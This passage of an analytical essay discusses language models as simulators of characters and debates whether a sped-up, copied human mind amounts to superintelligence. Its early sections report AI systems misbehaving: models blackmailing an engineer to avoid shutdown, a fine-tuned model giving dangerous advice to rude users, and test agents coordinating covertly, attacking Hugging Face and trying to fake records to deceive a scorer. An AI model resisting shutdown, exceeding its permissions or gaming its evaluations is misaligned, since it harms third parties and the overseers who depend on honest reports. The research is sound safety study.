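| Documents about good AI added | 9 | 6 |

Each question had two possible answers, so a model that chose at random would make the harmful choice half the time. The documents about harmful AI moved the model from slightly better than chance to about chance, and made no difference in situations they didn't cover. Removing writing about AI had a larger effect, and adding good examples had by far the largest.

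After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about harmful AI made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in later training. The model trained on the good examples kept its advantage. When a prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, it chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

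These models were small, and their post-training didn't include the kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. The questions also measured only which action a model would choose. A model can learn from stories that AI systems resist being switched off without gaining the ability to resist. The experiment therefore supports the third premise, that harmful characters are available, but provides little evidence about the second.

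Anthropic has reported a similar effect in its own models. In a test with an invented company, models from several developers blackmailed an engineer to avoid being switched off, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes Claude's behaviour mostly to its pretraining. Nearly all of the safety training at that time used ordinary chat, which did little to discourage bad behaviour when the model acted as an agent with tools.

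The company put it more bluntly on social media, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. The main evidence in *Teaching Claude why* is that training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. That shows that stories can reduce the behaviour, but it doesn't establish that stories about evil AI caused it. The web also contains a lot of text about people who use someone's secrets to keep their jobs, and good examples could have counteracted that too.

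In the same work, researchers trained Claude on scenes very like the test ones, in which it simply did the right thing, and the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the scenes so that Claude also thought through its values, the rate fell to 3%. If training had only taught the model how such scenes end, the written reasons shouldn't have helped so much. The reasons seem instead to have affected the character, who then behaved better in other scenes. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test, but also that its methods can't yet rule out catastrophic actions in other situations.

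A model can learn bad behavior from human characters as well as from AI ones. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people helping other people. In 100 of them, the person asking for help became rude, and the helper stayed friendly but began to give subtly harmful advice. The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations about subjects the stories hadn't covered. It gave harmful advice 16% of the time when the user was rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9% of conversations.

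In one conversation, the model gave careful advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. After an insult, it recommended bypassing the breaker. None of the stories could have supplied that answer, so the model had learned something more general than a phrase, and it used what it knew about electricity to do harm. But the harmful plan had only one step, and nobody put an obstacle in its way.

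The researchers also found that the model picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled the Assistant. When helpful characters often mentioned bees and dismissive ones often mentioned crows, the model tended to mention bees. A decent helper who retaliates when provoked may therefore be a worse influence than an obvious villain. This supports what the third premise says about ordinary people under pressure, which gets less attention than what it says about liars and schemers.

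Texts don't explain all misbehaviour, though, and good ones don't always protect against it. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on about 56,000 documents that described cheating on a test's scoring as compatible with being a good AI. The documents' reasoning was that such cheating shows developers where their tests are faulty. The researchers hoped the model could then learn to cheat without becoming worse in other ways, but the documents didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues also found that their good examples gave no protection when later training taught a model one narrow bad habit.

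Tests may also bring out the bad character. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes some apparent misbehaviour to models giving researchers what they seem to want. When a test involves an invented company, an engineer with a secret and an AI about to be switched off, the plot is obvious, and a model that blackmails the engineer may be finishing the story. But it would presumably do the same in a real company whose situation resembled the plot.

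### The case for familiar motives

Some people think simulating humans makes AI safer. Will Petillo (2025), introducing a series of posts in *Simulators vs Agents*, suggested that an AI might behave safely "not because it is aligned, but because it simulates things that are". He added that this brings a new risk, because some of the simulated characters may be dangerous or deceptive.

The post *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, by Petillo and colleagues, sets out the reasoning. People care about more things than anyone can list, so a powerful system that pursues a fixed list of goals will sacrifice whatever the list leaves out. A system that starts with goals, and learns about the world only to achieve them, has no reason to stop. A simulated person comes from a model that first learned roughly what people value, and the person holds those values alongside any goal they adopt. Byrnes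 gives much the same explanation for why current models aren't ruthless.

Petillo and colleagues use share trading as an example. An AI built to pursue profit will consider insider trading whenever it is profitable. If its developers punish it for breaking the law, it learns to avoid detection. A simulated trader behaves as a person in that job would. Most people are fairly decent and will refuse, but some give in if the pressure is strong enough, so the company could push the simulated trader into fraud at any time. Petillo and colleagues rate this risk as mild to moderate.

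A small daily risk can add up. If the simulated trader has an independent 99.9% chance of resisting temptation each day, the chance of at least one crime in 250 trading days is 1 − 0.999^250, or about 22%. Human traders have such lapses too, and banks employ compliance officers to catch them.

A reader objected that humans are not aligned, because they have their own goals, don't automatically want what a user wants, and make bad slaves. One of the writers agreed and explained that the post had meant safety from unlimited pursuit of alien goals, which is only part of what people usually mean by alignment.

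That concession matters more as the simulated person becomes more powerful. People often behave well because they need one another and can't easily escape the consequences of what they do. Tyrants have mostly had familiar motives, such as pride, fear and loyalty to friends, and their power made those motives dangerous. A simulated person who thinks much faster than everyone else, or runs in thousands of copies, would be free of many ordinary restraints. Familiar motives would still have some value, because an ambitious person is easier to predict than a paperclip maximizer, but people might be unable to stop the simulated person even if they knew what it wanted.

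*Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* also warns that further training towards a goal could weaken the simulated person's broader values, or lead to an agent that uses the simulator to understand and manipulate people. Current models have had a lot of this training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test in which AI agents had to break into software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. It intended the agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over a few days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran their own code on its servers.

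Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that a fault in the test had made impossible. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a proof obtained in the wrong way, though OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. So they looked for ways to fake the record or deceive the scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

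The incident leaves little doubt about the fourth premise. In Alexander's 2023 example, a user had to be foolish enough to run the code. These agents ran commands themselves, and they reached each other and an outside company even though OpenAI had tried to isolate them.

It also poses a problem for a simple story-generator view. The agents divided up the work, tried one approach after another and recorded what failed. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Typical hacking scenes in stories don't include such laborious work. METR thinks the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, though the investigators saw no sign that the group found a general way to deceive the scorer.

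A defender of the story-generator view could reply that much of this followed patterns in text. Programmers' forums are full of people sharing partial results, and accounts of real break-ins describe steps that worked. An agent that opened the message board was reading hundreds of messages from conspirators, and the most natural continuation was another message from a conspirator. This would explain why, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" on discovering the board, as a character in a film might.

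On the simulation view, the agents behaved like people with an impossible assignment who find colleagues in the same position. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined anyway, saying that the research would be useful and that they wanted to help their peers. This fits the prediction by Petillo and colleagues that decent characters will give way under pressure. However, at least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

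Reinforcement learning could explain the behaviour even if the models were neither telling a story nor simulating a person. If training rewarded them for passing automatic tests, they might have learned to look for whatever gets a pass from a scorer, and their talk about peers might have had little influence on what they did. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so we can't tell from its report whether this explanation is right. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read the very long records, and about 7% of the records they examined contained some falsified actions.

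A planner trying to understand a scorer should lose interest in Hugging Face if the attack reveals nothing about the scorer, whereas a character in a story would see the attack through because it is the climax. The agents' activity against Hugging Face did fall sharply on 12 July, and METR thinks the lack of useful results was part of the reason. But many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, had ended by that morning for reasons METR doesn't know, so we can't tell from the fall how many agents would have given up.

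## The argument from a speeded-up Einstein

The attack on Hugging Face suggested that AI agents can do more together than alone. Some people go much further and think that enough copies of a system with human ability, running fast enough, would amount to superintelligence. The idea is older than language models, and one recent version is about Albert Einstein.

### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence that the book distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and improves by adding members or organizing them better. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people do work that other animals can't.

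*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of the first form, a simulated human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is about right, since four hours at that speed would allow four and a half years of thought. At a million times human speed, one working day would allow nearly a thousand years. Bostrom adds that such a mind would watch a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours. At 10,000 times human speed, it would wait about 75 minutes for the cup to fall one metre.

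Adding people helps with fewer tasks than speeding one person up. Someone who looks up a fact at ten times the normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner. Leo and Pablo also give Bostrom's condition, in *Collective superintelligence*, that a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many general fields. Today's scientific community can't meet this condition because it is one of those current systems and would have to outperform itself.

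The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that speed was the important part. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a single human insight. He called a fast mind of human quality "weakly superhuman" and thought that strong superhumanity would require something more, though he found it hard to say what. He still took the weak kind seriously. Suppose captors lock someone in a house, and the prisoner thinks a million times faster than they do. The prisoner could plan for five years in less than three minutes of the captors' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with helpful advice that would also lead to escape.

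In a reply on a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) used the same example of a dog but doubted that the two kinds were sharply distinct. If a superintelligence runs on a computer, a person with enough time and paper could work through its steps by hand. A dog can't follow written instructions at any speed, so the comparison between dogs and people may fail here. But the person might not understand the result, and the work could take longer than the age of the universe. Bostrom accepted that "qualitatively superior" might be the least misleading description in practice.

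Two philosophers rule out the weak kind of superintelligence by definition. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) assumes that a mind doesn't become more intelligent by running faster. He reserves "superintelligence" for a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Murray Shanahan (2012), who later co-wrote the paper on role play, imagines a society of human-level AIs living at very high speed with no shortage of resources, and asks what would still be beyond it. He suggests that people can't stop dividing the world into a subject and its objects. He thinks this is why they make no progress on the problem of consciousness, and that larger, faster or more numerous human minds wouldn't make any either.

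A fast Einstein is therefore no more intelligent than the original on Chalmers's terms. Bostrom's general definition is about performance, which normally includes how long the work takes, so a fast Einstein would greatly exceed human performance, at least in physics.

### Aaronson's example

In June 2022, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote an essay on GPT-3 for the blog of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. Pinker thinks the concept of general intelligence is meaningless. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a player who wants to win is stupid for one who wants to lose, so hethinks there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He predicted "better and better gadgets" but no superintelligence.

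In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence, but he offered an example that he thought almost anyone would call superintelligent.

The argument begins with an AI that says whatever Einstein would say in a given situation. Aaronson thinks such an AI is possible because a computer could, in principle, simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Nobody can do this now, partly because the pathologist who removed the brain preserved it in warm formaldehyde, which destroyed its detailed structure. But the argument requires only that such a simulation could exist.

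Next, the computer runs the simulation a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, the simulated Einstein would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Those times match the history, because Einstein published the first theory in 1905 and completed the second in 1915, and the speedup shortens a year to about nine hours and ten years to less than four days. After one calendar year, the AI would have thought whatever Einstein would have thought in a millennium at his peak. Aaronson gives it a comfortable simulated study and lets it talk to human physicists and ask them to perform experiments, though their answers will seem extremely slow to it.

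Aaronson then adds the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen, and Pinker himself, all at the same speed. They can talk to one another and to thousands of copies of themselves. Aaronson expects that they would quickly become the main intellectual force on earth, and that people would have little left to do but understand their ideas and put them into practice. He would call them superintelligent on that basis, even though they would still have limited power over the physical world.

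In Bostrom's terms, the example starts with a speed superintelligence and turns it into a collective one. It never includes a mind of higher quality than the best human minds. Aaronson used only copies of real people because he didn't want to assume anything that might be impossible.

He was offering a proof that superintelligence is possible. He didn't expect developers to build AI by copying brains, any more than engineers built aeroplanes by copying birds. He wrote that someone could accept everything he said and still believe that all AI research so far had covered 0.00001% of the distance. He meant the example to show that whether AI will reach superintelligence is an engineering question, which philosophy can't settle in advance.

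### A brain, not a body of text

This argument relies heavily on the possibility of simulating a brain, which doesn't carry over to a language model. A simulated brain would go through the steps that Einstein's brain went through, including those he never wrote down, but a language model is trained only on text. It could write a convincing scene in which Einstein makes a discovery without discovering anything itself, and if its training text is recent, that text already describes relativity.

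Pinker made a similar complaint. He wrote that Einstein thought by visualizing physical situations and manipulating equations, whereas developers would train a network on billions of solved physics problems and hope that it absorbed the patterns. One reader mentioned that Einstein, at 16, had imagined travelling at the speed of light with a mirror and wondered whether he would see his reflection. Aaronson answered that a neuron-by-neuron simulation would necessarily be able to do the same, but he agreed that the question was whether any AI that people can build in practice could do it.

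Some people deny even that a computer could simulate a brain. Aaronson thinks they have to agree with the physicist Roger Penrose that the brain uses physical processes no computer can reproduce. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be an AI. Philosophers such as John Searle object that an emulation could behave just like a person without having a mind. Chalmers replies that one can measure intelligence by behaviour alone for this purpose, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

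Chalmers also points out that Penrose's view doesn't rule out human-level AI, since engineers might build a device that uses the same unknown physics. That would preserve the first step of Aaronson's example but not the second, because nobody knows whether such a device could run a thousand times faster than a brain.

People usually support the second step by comparing the speeds of transistors and neurons. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, points out that a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If imitating one firing took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, transistors running at a billion operations a second would still be 10,000 times faster than the neuron. But a brain's neurons all work at once, so a computer would also need enough transistors to imitate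 them all at once, and the comparison doesn't establish how many that is.

### Einstein on politics, and the search for theories

Pinker's first objection to the fast Einstein was that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein." Einstein was less impressive on quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he announced that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs unless it submitted to such a government. A simulated Russell could have recommended this in nanoseconds, and Pinker didn't see why anyone would call that superintelligent.

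Mateus Araújo, a reader, replied that a superintelligence needn't be perfect in every field and that producing relativity in a couple of hours would be enough for him. Bostrom's definition is stricter because it covers virtually all domains, so Pinker is right about a single simulated physicist. Pinker's point has less force against the group, whose members can specialize, but the group would still need some way of knowing whom to believe. For example, someone in it would have to recognize that Einstein's and Russell's brilliance was no reason to take their advice on foreign policy.

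Pinker also argued that speed makes little difference to an exponential search. Suppose that writing down a theory takes a series of yes-or-no choices. Ten choices allow 2^10, or 1,024, different theories. If checking every theory with 50 choices takes a career, someone who works a thousand times faster can check every theory with about 60, which is a small gain if the true theory has 200. A reader objected that a search a thousand times faster is a thousand times faster. Both are right, because the reader means how soon the search finds a given theory and Pinker means how complicated a theory it can reach.

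Aaronson replied that Pinker had overlooked Einstein's unusual ability to know where to look. Einstein used that ability to find relativity without going through possible theories one by one, and the simulation would have it before anyone speeded it up. This is a good answer for relativity, but it leaves open what the simulated Einstein would do with the rest of his thousand years.

If Einstein's first great discovery takes ten years of thought and each later one takes ten times as long as the one before, the fast Einstein makes three discoveries in the ten calendar years the original Einstein needs for one. He has 10,000 years to think in that time. He spends 10 on the first discovery, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third, which doesn't leave enough time to finish the fourth. If the later discoveries were no harder than the first, he would make a thousand. Aaronson said the fast Einstein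 might not achieve much more than the real one, but he considered this a radical position that needed an argument.

### Waiting for the world

Pinker's third objection was that science needs data. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials take time to produce results, and scientists use those results to decide where to look next. Pinker wrote, "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold".

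Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a project takes ten years, and that a scientist spends nine of them thinking and one waiting for cultures to grow, equipment to arrive and instruments to collect data. At a thousand times the speed, the nine years of thought take 3.3 days, but the waiting still takes a year. The project is finished about 9.9 times sooner. If w is the share of the time spent waiting and s is the speed-up of everything else, then:

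overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With s at 1,000, it gives these results:

| Share of time spent waiting | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 10% | 9.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

If waiting takes up 10% of the time a project needs, even an infinitely fast mind finishes it only ten times sooner. At a thousand times human speed, the engineer with a failing project could do a week's thinking in ten minutes, but a part that takes two days to arrive would still take two days, which would feel to her like five and a half years.

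But she could do something else in the meantime, and so could the scientist. During the year that one experiment runs, the fast scientist could do nine years' worth of thinking on each of about 110 other projects. Each project would still take about a year, but with enough laboratories the scientist's total output could rise almost a thousandfold. So the 9.9 applies only to a single project, or to a chain of projects in which each depends on the results of the last. For unrelated projects, the number of laboratories and of people or machines to work in them limits the scientist's output.

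More thought can also make some waiting unnecessary. Araújo argued that the theoretical basis of special relativity, Newtonian mechanics and classical electromagnetism, was in place by 1862, so a superintelligence could have found the theory then, 43 years before Einstein did. Working out the geometry for general relativity needs no experiments, so that theory could have arrived 53 years early. These are good examples of discoveries delayed by a lack of thought rather than data, but Araújo chose them with hindsight. A fast physicist in 1862 would have had hundreds of promising ideas, most of them wrong, and would have needed evidence to choose between them. Astronomers tested general relativity during the total eclipse of 1919. Total eclipses occur somewhere on earth about every 18 months, and a mind running a thousand times faster would experience that wait as 1,500 years.

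Another reader suggested that the AIs could try out their theories in simulated worlds. This works when the rules are known, as in chess or much of engineering. But a simulation can't show whether a new theory of physics is true, because it runs on whatever physics its programmers gave it.

The same arithmetic limits what Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose that computer speeds double every two years and that AIs take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years, but the designers are then twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, after which the speed is infinite. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics would stop this somewhere, but manufacturing would slow it down much sooner. If building each new generation of chips takes three months, no doubling can take less than three months, however fast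 the designers think.

### A mediocre scientist and Einstein's later years

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who took part in the emails that led to the debate, replied to Aaronson by imagining a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejects relativity, atomic theory, the kinetic theory of heat and Darwinian evolution. Sped up a thousandfold, this man would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthrough. Yet Davis didn't think Einstein was a thousand times more intelligent than him, and the man might have scored just as well on an IQ test. Davis concluded that genius has little to do with speed. He was willing to believe that a sped-up Einstein would have produced the papers of 1905 in a day and general relativity in a week, but he thought nobody could be confident about how much more would have followed.

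Aaronson chose Einstein precisely because he wasn't mediocre, so Davis's example doesn't refute Aaronson's. But it does show how much the argument depends on the accuracy of the simulation. A sped-up simulation with Einstein's knowledge and skill but slightly too much respect for accepted opinion might produce thousands of competent papers and never find relativity.

*Einstein-Years*, by the physicist von Hippel, notes that the only evidence about a long run of Einstein's thought is his 76-year life. After his great discoveries, Einstein worked for decades on a unified theory of physics and, as far as von Hippel knows, made no useful progress. Von Hippel has never seen anyone cite the work. Aaronson did specify an Einstein at his peak, but von Hippel thinks people exaggerate the effect of age on physicists. In his view, Einstein had the right background, temperament and interests for certain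 problems, including a readiness to take other people's mathematics seriously as physics, and he built on each success until his approach stopped being useful. Von Hippel suspects that any genius given a thousand years would run out of useful ideas.

One life is very little evidence, but Einstein's supports the position Aaronson had called radical. It also suggests that a thousand copies of him might not help much, because they would all be interested in the same unified theory.

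### A community of scientists

Von Hippel added that none of this matters to Aaronson's main point. A century of work by many physicists produced the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, though a century of Einstein's thought alone wouldn't have. If the AI simulates a whole population of scientists, with new geniuses appearing over time, the argument works again. Such an AI would cost far more and be much harder to build, but Aaronson only needs it to be possible.

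Aaronson gave Davis much the same answer. He regretted choosing Einstein if it made people think he believed in the lone genius, and he asked Davis to imagine a community of great thinkers running a thousand times faster. In that scenario, someone could click a button to get a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize or a computer science paper good enough for a leading conference.

Davis thought that novels don't come from thinking alone. If someone had speeded up Austen in 1813, she might have written *Pride and Prejudice* in a few minutes, but speeding her up again wouldn't have produced *Emma*, let alone *Middlemarch*, because a great novel draws on a lifetime of experience. If the whole of human history ran a thousand times faster, he added, everything would happen a thousand times faster, and he asked, "So what?" Aaronson asked what Davis would say if the simulated Austen wrote a thousand more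 novels, and literary scholars who had never read Austen judged them at least as good as the real ones. His question describes success but gives no reason to expect it. A better reply to Davis is that the simulation could include a society for Austen to live in. Her experience would then speed up along with her thinking, though the simulation would have to get the society right as well as the novelist.

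A larger community doesn't necessarily discover more. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted the entries on four lists of significant advances in science and technology. By his estimate, the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. On those figures, the extra scientists didn't increase the rate of significant advances. He blamed the way science is organized, saying that most discoveries go unnoticed because researchers can read only so many papers.

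Other readers thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist gave the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, required little more than attaching a few wires to a piece of it. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking two large, perfectly clean sheets with another material between them, then destroying the surface they had been built on. The physicist also doubted an apparent implication of the commenter's figures, that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. Nobody in the discussion had data that could decide between the two explanations.

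The explanation matters for Aaronson's community. If the trouble is that nobody can keep up with the reading, then adding scientists makes it worse, but speeding up everyone doesn't, because they also read a thousand times faster. A fast community would at least get through a thousand years of ordinary science in a year, apart from the waiting. If the easy discoveries are gone, those thousand years might produce disappointingly few new ones.

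### What the objections leave standing

Aaronson asked Davis whether he thought the fast community was impossible, was possible but would never happen, or might well happen but wouldn't count as superintelligence. If Davis believed the third, Aaronson said, they were arguing about a word, which didn't interest him much. Davis answered that the word matters because it encourages people to think of intelligence as a single quantity that great physicists and great novelists both have a lot of.

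None of the objections shows that the community is impossible. Anyone who thinks a computer could simulate a brain has good reason to accept that it could also simulate many brains and run them faster than the originals. But the objections lower what one can expect from the community, more in some fields than in others. In pure mathematics, where almost nobody waits for an experiment, it might work at nearly its full speed. In medicine, it might finish a given line of research only two or ten times sooner, though a factor of ten would still fit a century of medical progress into a decade.

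Vinge's question about the dog remains open, since every member of the community has a human mind. Bostrom's partial answer is that any of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a fast community might design a mind of higher quality than its members' own. The community would still have to discover how to do this, and nobody knows how hard that is.

Aaronson came to think the whole disagreement was about how much intellectual ability can change the world by itself. He suggested that civilization was about to find out by experiment. Either the new thinking machines would achieve little for lack of material from the physical world, or their ideas would change the world far more than the internet did.

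### Superpowers and nuclear vacuum cleaners

The debate resumed in July, after Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker himself defends the measurement of general intelligence in people. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. Constantin wondered why one couldn't imagine much more *g* than any human has.

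In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson published the full answer in which Pinker compared *g* to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines often have good sound systems, but this correlation doesn't explain how an engine works, and imagining a car with an enormous rating doesn't help anyone build one. Pinker also noted that programs from the 1970s could beat people at parts of an IQ test, such as remembering strings of digits, but that this was no use for curing cancer.

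He then compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision, great strength and so on, and would recognize Superman on meeting him. Some machines fly and others detect X-rays, but they use different technologies. No single thing called superpower produces all these abilities, and a person can't gain them by taking more and more steroids.

Aaronson thought Pinker had changed his position. A perpetual motion machine is a coherent idea, because people would know one if they saw it, but the laws of physics forbid it. If people would also recognize superintelligence, the only question left was whether it could exist, and Aaronson saw no physical law against it. The human brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on little energy and be light enough to carry around, and it evolved under no pressure to be good at algebraic number theory. So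 it would be surprising if the brain were anywhere near the physical limit on intelligence.

By this point, Aaronson was defending a stronger claim than he had in June. He now meant a mind that exceeds von Neumann in insight as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person, and explicitly not just one that calculates faster. This is closer to Bostrom's quality superintelligence and to what Vinge wanted. The fast Einstein doesn't prove that such a mind is possible, because that argument relied on copying people who had existed. The limits on the human brain only make such a mind plausible.

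Pinker replied that many possible things never happen. In the 1960s, people predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which break no law of physics but would be very hard to make and bring little benefit. He had expected AI to surpass human drivers long before 2022, since a driver controls so little, but years of work and enormous investment hadn't achieved it. Surpassing people at everything would mean solving many problems of that kind. He also asked what economic reason anyone would have to duplicate an entire human, when a tool that does one job well is hard enough to build.

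Aaronson answered by imagining a 19th-century sceptic who is told of a future device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic asks why anyone would put such different abilities into one machine when each is so hard to achieve alone. This would have been sensible advice to engineers at the start of a century of work, but wrong as an argument that the computer was an incoherent idea. Aaronson thought that much of his remaining disagreement with Pinker was about timescale.

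The example of the computer may also answer Pinker's question about economic reasons. Nobody had to want all those abilities in one device, because a machine that can run any program was cheaper than a separate machine for each job. Similarly, a developer who trains a language model to predict all kinds of text gets some imitation of physicists, novelists and politicians from the same training, without deciding that an entire human is worth duplicating.

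## Whether language models meet the conditions of the argument

Four features of Aaronson's speeded-up Einstein matter: he has the real Einstein's abilities, he thinks much faster, he works with many copies of himself and other people, and he goes on learning for a thousand years. A simulated brain would get Einstein's abilities and his capacity to keep learning from the original, but a language model isn't guaranteed to have either.

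The best-known description of an AI that would have something like all four is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei imagined a system, probably similar in form to a language model, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer and work alone for days or weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

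He repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he compared the system to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, as Fortune (2026) reported. He expects groups of linked chips to be large enough to run millions of copies of it by about 2027.

Amodei doesn't claim that the geniuses would be simulations of particular people. He assumes their ability, whereas Aaronson's argument gets it from simulating Einstein. But Amodei relies on speed and numbers in much the same way.

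### Matching a person's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, compared simulated people with the real people they were based on. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their childhoods, families, work and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, which social scientists use to study American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments.

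For each participant, the researchers gave a language model some information about the person and told it to answer as that person would. They withheld the person's answer to whatever question they were testing. Two weeks later, the participants answered the questions again, and their second answers matched their first 79.5% of the time. A revised version of the study used Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, for the main simulations, with these results on 150 survey questions:

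| How the answer was predicted | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

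People often quote the interview result as a share of the participants' own consistency. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), for example, cites a figure of 85% for interview-based simulations. On the revised numbers it would be 87% (69.4 ÷ 79.5), but giving everybody the most common answer already scores 75% on this scale. The interview closes half of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, and the interview and survey answers together close two-thirds of it.

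That is still a real improvement, and it comes from knowing about the individual. A model given only demographic facts did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. The extra information also raised the correlation between simulated and actual personality scores from 0.73 to 0.86. When people took the test twice, their own scores correlated at 0.95.

It is harder to tell whether the model was simulating anyone. Park and colleagues also trained a set of decision trees, a standard statistical method that sorts people by a series of yes-or-no splits. The trees used each person's demographics and other survey answers, and got 72.6% right, almost the same as Claude with both sources. They had an advantage because they were trained on other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. But a set of decision trees does not simulate a person thinking about religion.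 A model could therefore score highly on a survey either by simulating a person or by using patterns in which opinions go together.

The economic games were a harder test because they measured what people did. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another. The interviews and surveys didn't make the simulations more accurate in these games. The average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with both richer sources, while people who played again two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21. The simulated players' choices were also closer than the real players' to the one that earns the most money. This is some evidence against the hope of Petillo and colleagues that simulated people would have ordinary human restraint, although small sums in a game are poor evidence about how anyone would handle power.

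Park and colleagues also found that simulated people tend to give less varied answers than real people do, and that their attitudes fit together too neatly. Richer information restored 57% of the missing variation. A simulation that errs towards the average may still be useful for studying voters, but that error is especially damaging when simulating Einstein, whose value lay in disagreeing with nearly every physicist alive. However, the study measured variety in opinions, so it doesn't show that a model would make exceptional people less able.

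Groups are easier to simulate than individuals. Suppose 60 people in a village of 100 favour a new road, and a model assigns "yes" to 60 villagers at random and "no" to the rest. It gets the total exactly right, but on average it is right about only 52 of the villagers (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* predicted groups' survey answers in this way, without interviewing anyone. It measured error as the share of answers that would have to move from one option to another for the prediction to match the real survey. On questions kept out of training, the error was about 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for using the national result for every group. So the model captured some of the differences between groups, but most of its accuracy came from predicting roughly what the whole country thinks.

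### Matching what a person can do

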